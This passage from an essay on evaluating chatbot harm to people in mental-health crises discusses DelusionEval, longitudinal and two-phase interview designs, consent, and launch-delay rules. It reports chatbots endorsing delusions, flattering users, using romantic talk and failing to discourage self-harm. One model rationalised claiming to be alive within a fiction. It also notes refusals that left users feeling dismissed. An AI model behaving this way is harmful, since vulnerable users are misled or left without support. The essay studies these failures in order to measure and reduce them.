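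An outside evaluation published in August 2026 allows some comparison between companies, including Google. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for support to help make the simulated users more realistic.

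These tests mostly score a model's replies to simulated users. Clinicians help define a good reply, and usage data helps make the users realistic, but this kind of test can't show whether using a model leads someone to lose sleep or stop seeing friends. OpenAI does use reports from real users in its testing. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a test based on cases that users flagged, but it appears under hallucinations (false statements by the model), not mental health.

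### Using interviews to decide what to count

One way to combine the methods is to interview people first and use what they say to design a classifier. Take the people in the study by Chandra and colleagues who felt worse after a chatbot refused to help them. A company that wanted to know how often this happens could proceed as follows:

1. Interview people who felt dismissed by a refusal, and others who got a refusal and didn't mind.
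2. After each person has told the story from memory, open the chat log together and ask which messages mattered.
3. Write a definition that separates the two kinds of refusal, with borderline examples.
4. Have two people label several hundred conversations independently, and revise the definition where they disagree.
5. Test a classifier against a fresh set of human labels, then run it on a large sample.
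6. Show some of the flagged conversations to the original interviewees and ask whether this is what they meant.

If the study left out the people who didn't mind being refused, the company might conclude that all refusals are harmful, when the problem may be refusals that offer no alternative to someone who has already tried everything else.

This approach suits harms that people recognise and that leave some trace in the transcript. It can't produce a classifier that detects when a user has stopped phoning a friend but never mentions it. It is also slow, though a definition can be used for years once written.

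### From harmed users to a test

Companies can also turn real cases into a test for every new model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) does this with the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The logs come from the same collection used in the earlier study of delusional spirals, and the test covers 16 chatbot behaviours from that study, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

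The researchers used software to find excerpts of up to 20 messages that seemed to show one of these behaviours. Eight team members then checked them by hand, leaving 589 different excerpts. For each user message in an excerpt, the model being tested receives the real conversation up to that point and writes its own reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores the reply. The next test returns to the original log, so the tested model's replies never affect what the user types.

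| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original logs | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Relationship talk, such as romantic affection | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

The first column is an unfair baseline because the researchers chose these excerpts for the chatbot's bad behavior, so almost any second attempt would look better, even one by the same model. ChatGPT may also have had instructions or memories of earlier chats that the test leaves out. Comparing the second and third columns is fairer and shows a large improvement. Progress was uneven elsewhere. Relationship talk was more common in Claude Opus 4.7 (27.0%) than in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%), and Grok 4.20 produced delusional content in about 70% of replies. All of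 these models came out before GPT-6.

A Qwen model's written reasoning showed how it could go wrong while concluding that it was following the rules. When a user talked about AI sentience, the model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. It treated the conversation as fiction, though the user may not have.

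The test has several weaknesses. Some people contributed only three excerpts and others as many as 99. The software that replaced people's names sometimes inserted full names with professional titles, which might have let a model recognize the test. The published agreement between the classifier and human raters was measured in the earlier study, which used a different model for scoring. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't show that a model is clinically safe.

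Simulated users still could not replace personal accounts. The researchers knew which logs to examine because 18 people had said they were harmed. With users' permission, a company could use complaints like the one Allan Brooks sent to OpenAI to choose which conversations to examine, then add those conversations to the tests for its next model.

### Following a conversation over time

Conversation length affects test results. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages before excerpts in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The increase came partly from the longer logs containing more bad replies for the model to imitate. Even after the researchers allowed for that, every 100 extra messages added about four percentage points of delusional content and about six of relationship talk in GPT-5.4. A company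 that tested only short conversations would have underestimated both.

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests should judge how a whole conversation develops instead of scoring a single reply or the final one. They compare the usual approach to offering alcohol programmes only to people who are visibly jaundiced. Their proposed measures include how many turns pass before the first sign of danger, whether the chatbot keeps challenging a false belief, and how certain the user sounds as the conversation goes on.

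*The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* gives the example of someone who at first describes self-harm as the only way to stop their thoughts, then slowly starts to name alternatives. The paper points out that a filter might flag several messages in that conversation even though the conversation is helping. A conversation that drifts from small talk towards danger might never set off the filter.

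OpenAI has published one test of this kind. According to Morrin and colleagues, it ran for 40 turns and covered suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version's performance stayed steady. Because real spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges, Morrin and colleagues suggest checking short tests against some much longer ones.

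DelusionEval shows how a model replies late in a bad conversation, but not how the user would respond, because the user's next message is already fixed. Even if a new model's reply would have talked the user out of a belief, that message stays the same. Simulated users can react to the new reply, but then the result depends on how well a language model imitates a person losing touch with reality.

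People may also write similar things in very different states of mind, and longer transcripts can't solve that problem. The psychiatrists who co-wrote the paper say that sometimes their "highest risk patients are the ones who say the least". They propose asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, then finding out how they slept. To study serious harm, they want people to be able to donate transcripts, which researchers could link, with their consent, to hospital admissions and other health records. Companies could then check whether their tests predict serious harm.

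### Using flags to choose whom to interview

A company can also start with the classifier and use its flags to choose whom to invite for interviews. This finds people who would never join a support group, including some who don't think anything is wrong. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and nobody met the threshold for a phone call. The reasons given were that the classifier was deliberately oversensitive and that the participants were not in acute danger.

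Following up only the people with flags can reveal false alarms but not missed cases. The company also has to interview a random sample of everyone else. Statisticians call this a two-phase design, and it has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on all users and divide them into flagged and unflagged.
2. Interview a random sample from each group. The interviewers should not know who was in which.
3. Scale the results up to the size of each group and add them together.

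Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a million users, or 10,000 people. The company interviews 200 of them, and 60 (30%) report serious harm. It also interviews 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged users, and 10 of those (1%) report serious harm. Then

harmed and flagged = 10,000 × 30% = 3,000

harmed but not flagged = 990,000 × 1% = 9,900

prevalence = (3,000 + 9,900) / 1,000,000 = 1.29%

share of harmed users whom the classifier caught = 3,000 / 12,900 ≈ 23%

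The classifier is useful, since people it flags are 30 times as likely to report harm as people it doesn't. But unflagged users are so numerous that most of the harm is among them. The company could wrongly trust the classifier because its 1% flag rate is close to the true rate of serious harm, 1.29%. However, 70% of the people it flagged were not seriously harmed, and it missed 77% of those who were.

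The weak point of the estimate is the 10 unflagged people. Each stands for 990 users, whereas each harmed person in the flagged group stands for only 50. With 10 cases in 1,000 interviews, the 95% confidence interval for the unflagged rate runs from 0.48% to 1.83%, which makes a large difference to the result even if the 30% is exactly right:

| Rate among unflagged users | Total harmed | Prevalence | Share the classifier caught |
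|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48% | About 7,800 | 0.78% | 39% |
| 1% | 12,900 | 1.29% | 23% |
| 1.83% | About 21,100 | 2.11% | 14% |

Roughly halving this range would take 4,000 interviews with unflagged users instead of 1,000. Interviewing more flagged users would hardly help.

The flags are useful because they lead the company to more people who can explain what happened, and because they show what the classifier misses. They barely improve the prevalence estimate. If the company ignored them and interviewed 1,200 users at random, its margin of error would be about 0.64 percentage points, compared with 0.61 for the two-phase design, but it would expect to meet about 15 harmed people instead of 70.

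Interview findings can be wrong too. If five of the 10 unflagged people blamed the chatbot for something it didn't cause, the estimate for that group would fall from 9,900 to 4,950. Because each case affects the estimate so much, someone should check each one against the chat log and, with permission, ask a person who knows the user.

### When people don't reply

The calculation assumes that the people who agree to an interview resemble those who don't. Harmed users might decline because they are ashamed, angry with the company or too ill to answer, or they might be more eager than other users to talk about what happened.

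| In both groups, compared with other users, harmed users are | True rate among flagged users | True rate among unflagged users | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely to take part | 46% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Equally likely | 30% | 1.0% | 1.29% |
| Twice as likely | 18% | 0.5% | 0.67% |

All three rows would produce the same interview results. More interviews would narrow the confidence interval without bringing it any closer to the truth.

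To look for nonresponse bias, the company can check whether people who declined used the chatbot for longer or had more severe flags than those who took part. It can ask those who declined a single question. It could also offer a random subset a larger payment to take part. If the rate of harm changes as more people take part, the original figure was probably biased. These checks can't reach people who have died or deleted their accounts, so the estimate covers only current users who are able to reply.

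### Running both at once

The third approach is to collect transcripts and personal accounts from the same people over the same period. The company recruits users who agree to share their logs, keep a short diary and give an interview every month or so. One team reads only the logs, and another reads only the diaries and interviews. Each team writes down who seems to have been harmed, how and when. The teams then compare findings and ask the participants about whatever doesn't match.

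Keeping the teams apart makes their agreement more meaningful, because an interviewer who has already read a flattering chat will tend to hear flattery in the participant's account. Vecchione and colleagues analysed their participants' interviews, diaries and chat logs together, which helps in understanding each person but is less suited to testing one source against another.

A panel is the best of the three designs for studying gradual change, because it starts before the change. It is a poor way to find rare crises. If 1.29% of users suffer serious harm, a panel of 500 would include only about six of them. Panel members who know that researchers will read their chats may also confide less in the chatbot. A panel still needs a comparison group to show that the chatbot caused any change.

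### Consent, distress and privacy

Suppose a man believes that his employer is spying on him through his phone, and he has told only a chatbot. If the chatbot's company then emailed him to say that his conversations suggest he might like to talk to a researcher, the email would very likely make him worse, because it would show him that his conversations were being monitored.

The company could reduce this risk by asking all users in advance whether it may contact them about research, and by sending everyone the same invitation. The invitation should say that the company chose some people with the help of automated analysis of conversations and others at random. Agreeing to an interview shouldn't mean agreeing to share a transcript, because transcripts can also contain the secrets of people like Daniel, who never agreed to any of this.

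If a classifier suggests that someone may be suicidal, the company should offer help before it asks for an interview. It needs a separate procedure for urgent cases, involving clinicians, whether or not the person takes part in research. Interviewers also need training, a way to reach a clinician during the call and permission to stop the interview. Waiting to interview people until they have recovered is kinder, but the company then learns about the worst cases later than the others.

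A two-phase study needs to link each flag to a person, which privacy systems can prevent. In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, for example, the researchers could not see who had each conversation. One possible compromise is for software to send the invitations inside the app without telling staff who received them. The researchers would learn a user's identity only if the user accepted, and would see only totals for those who declined. This protects most people's privacy, but it leaves a record on the company's servers of which users were flagged. A court or a hacker might obtain that record, so the company should delete it as soon as the study ends.

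Strict anonymity also limits what researchers can learn. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from its 185 accounts before passing them to Morrin and colleagues at King's College London, who received no contact information. This protected people who had written about psychosis and divorce, but it prevented the researchers from confirming diagnoses or asking follow-up questions.

### Cost and speed

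A large AI company could afford this work. Ten interviewers, each doing 40 one-hour interviews a week, would complete the 1,200 interviews in the two-phase example in three weeks. If one person in ten accepted, the company would have to invite 12,000 people. Analysis would take longer than the interviews, and clinicians would add to the cost. AI interviewers could reduce the cost of screening unflagged users, most of whom will have nothing serious to report, while people conduct the longer conversations.

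Keeping up with model releases is harder. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks, so a six-month diary study would have covered three or four versions of the model. DelusionEval appeared in August 2026, more than a year after many of the spirals that prompted this research, and no company will wait that long before each release.

Slow research doesn't have to delay model releases if it produces tests that can be run quickly. Finding harmed users, collecting logs and defining the harms takes a long time, but the company can then run the resulting test on a new model without recruiting more participants. It still needs long studies to find out what its tests miss, but it can run them while it continues to release models.

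Some qualitative work is quick enough to do during an A/B test. In a week, a company could interview 20 users of the new version, which would probably be enough to find a problem that one user in ten had noticed. Interviewers could ask each person to find the last time the chatbot disagreed with them, rather than whether they like the model, which ratings already cover. If most people trying the GPT-4o update had been unable to find an example, OpenAI would have had a much clearer warning than its testers' comments that the model felt "slightly off".

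### Who should do the research?

A company that measures the harm its product causes has an incentive to report a low number. It can do so without falsifying anything, by choosing a strict definition of harm, stopping interviews when the results look reassuring, or leaving an awkward study unpublished. More fundamentally, Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies design chatbots to keep people engaged, so checking individual replies for safety doesn't address the main cause of dependence.

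Outside researchers can publish results that a company would rather not see. They can also study people who use several chatbots or have stopped using them. A user who blames ChatGPT for a breakdown may prefer to talk to someone who doesn't work for OpenAI. But outsiders usually can't run a classifier over everyone's conversations or draw a random sample of users. They depend on volunteers, so their studies can't estimate how common a harm is.

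Outsiders have interests too. Academics get more attention for finding harm than for finding nothing, and support groups exist because their members believe that chatbots hurt them. Many of the researchers also take money from AI companies. OpenAI and Google supported the work on DelusionEval, and two of the King's College London researchers who studied the 185 accounts have had OpenAI funding for other research, though Morrin and colleagues state that OpenAI had no role in that study. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1% of replies on DelusionEval, so funding doesn't guarantee a favorable result, but it could still affect which questions researchers ask.

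I would have the company run the classifier and send out the invitations, because only it can. An outside team would conduct the interviews, keep the recordings and decide who was harmed, using a definition it had published before the first interview. The contract would let the team publish without the company's approval, except over the removal of personal details. Companies might object that this exposes them to lawsuits, since a report that 1.29% of users suffered serious harm would be useful to any plaintiff's lawyer. That deterrent may explain why a company would prefer not to know. It also gives regulators a good reason to require such studies of every large company, so that the most open one isn't alone in facing the legal risk.

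### When should a warning delay a launch?

OpenAI's promise to block launches because of qualitative signals doesn't specify how strong a signal has to be. A team with a launch deadline and good metrics will find it easy to dismiss a signal as too weak. A rule written in advance would remove that choice.

Suppose ten testers try each new model and each reports on it before they discuss it. If enough of them say that something is wrong, the company delays the launch for a week. During that week, staff collect the replies that bothered the testers, write a test for the problem and interview some users from the A/B test. The launch goes ahead if the new model does no worse than the current one. Otherwise, it goes ahead only if a named executive overrules the warning in writing.

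The obvious objection is that testers will complain about harmless changes. How often the rule causes a needless delay depends on how many complaints it requires. If each tester has a 30% chance of noticing a harmful fault and a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless update, and their judgments are independent, then

| Complaints needed to stop a launch | Harmful updates stopped | Harmless updates delayed |
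|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 65% |
| 2 | 85% | 26% |
| 3 | 62% | 7% |

Requiring two complaints seems reasonable if a delay lasts only a week. But testers who work together tend to notice and miss the same things, so a real team would probably do worse than the figures in the table.

Delay can also harm people. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut ChatGPT's undesired replies about mental health and suicide by well over half. If two testers had disliked the updated model's tone, the rule would have kept the previous model in use for another week. The rule should allow an exception for updates that fix a known danger, though staff will be tempted to claim that every update does.

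A rule would also have to define what counts as a fix. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, and was working to address them in training for future models. That may have been sensible, but the new prompt wouldn't automatically protect someone who reached the model through another company's app. A rule could require the company to repeat the failed tests everywhere people will use the model.

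Finally, testers might learn to keep quiet once a complaint can delay the work of hundreds of colleagues, or a company might choose testers who seldom complain. Anonymous reports would help with the first problem. For the second, the company could publish how often testers raised a warning, how often someone overruled it and what happened after each launch. After 20 or 30 launches, it would know whether a model that feels slightly off to testers usually turns out to be harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI had no published record from which to judge this.
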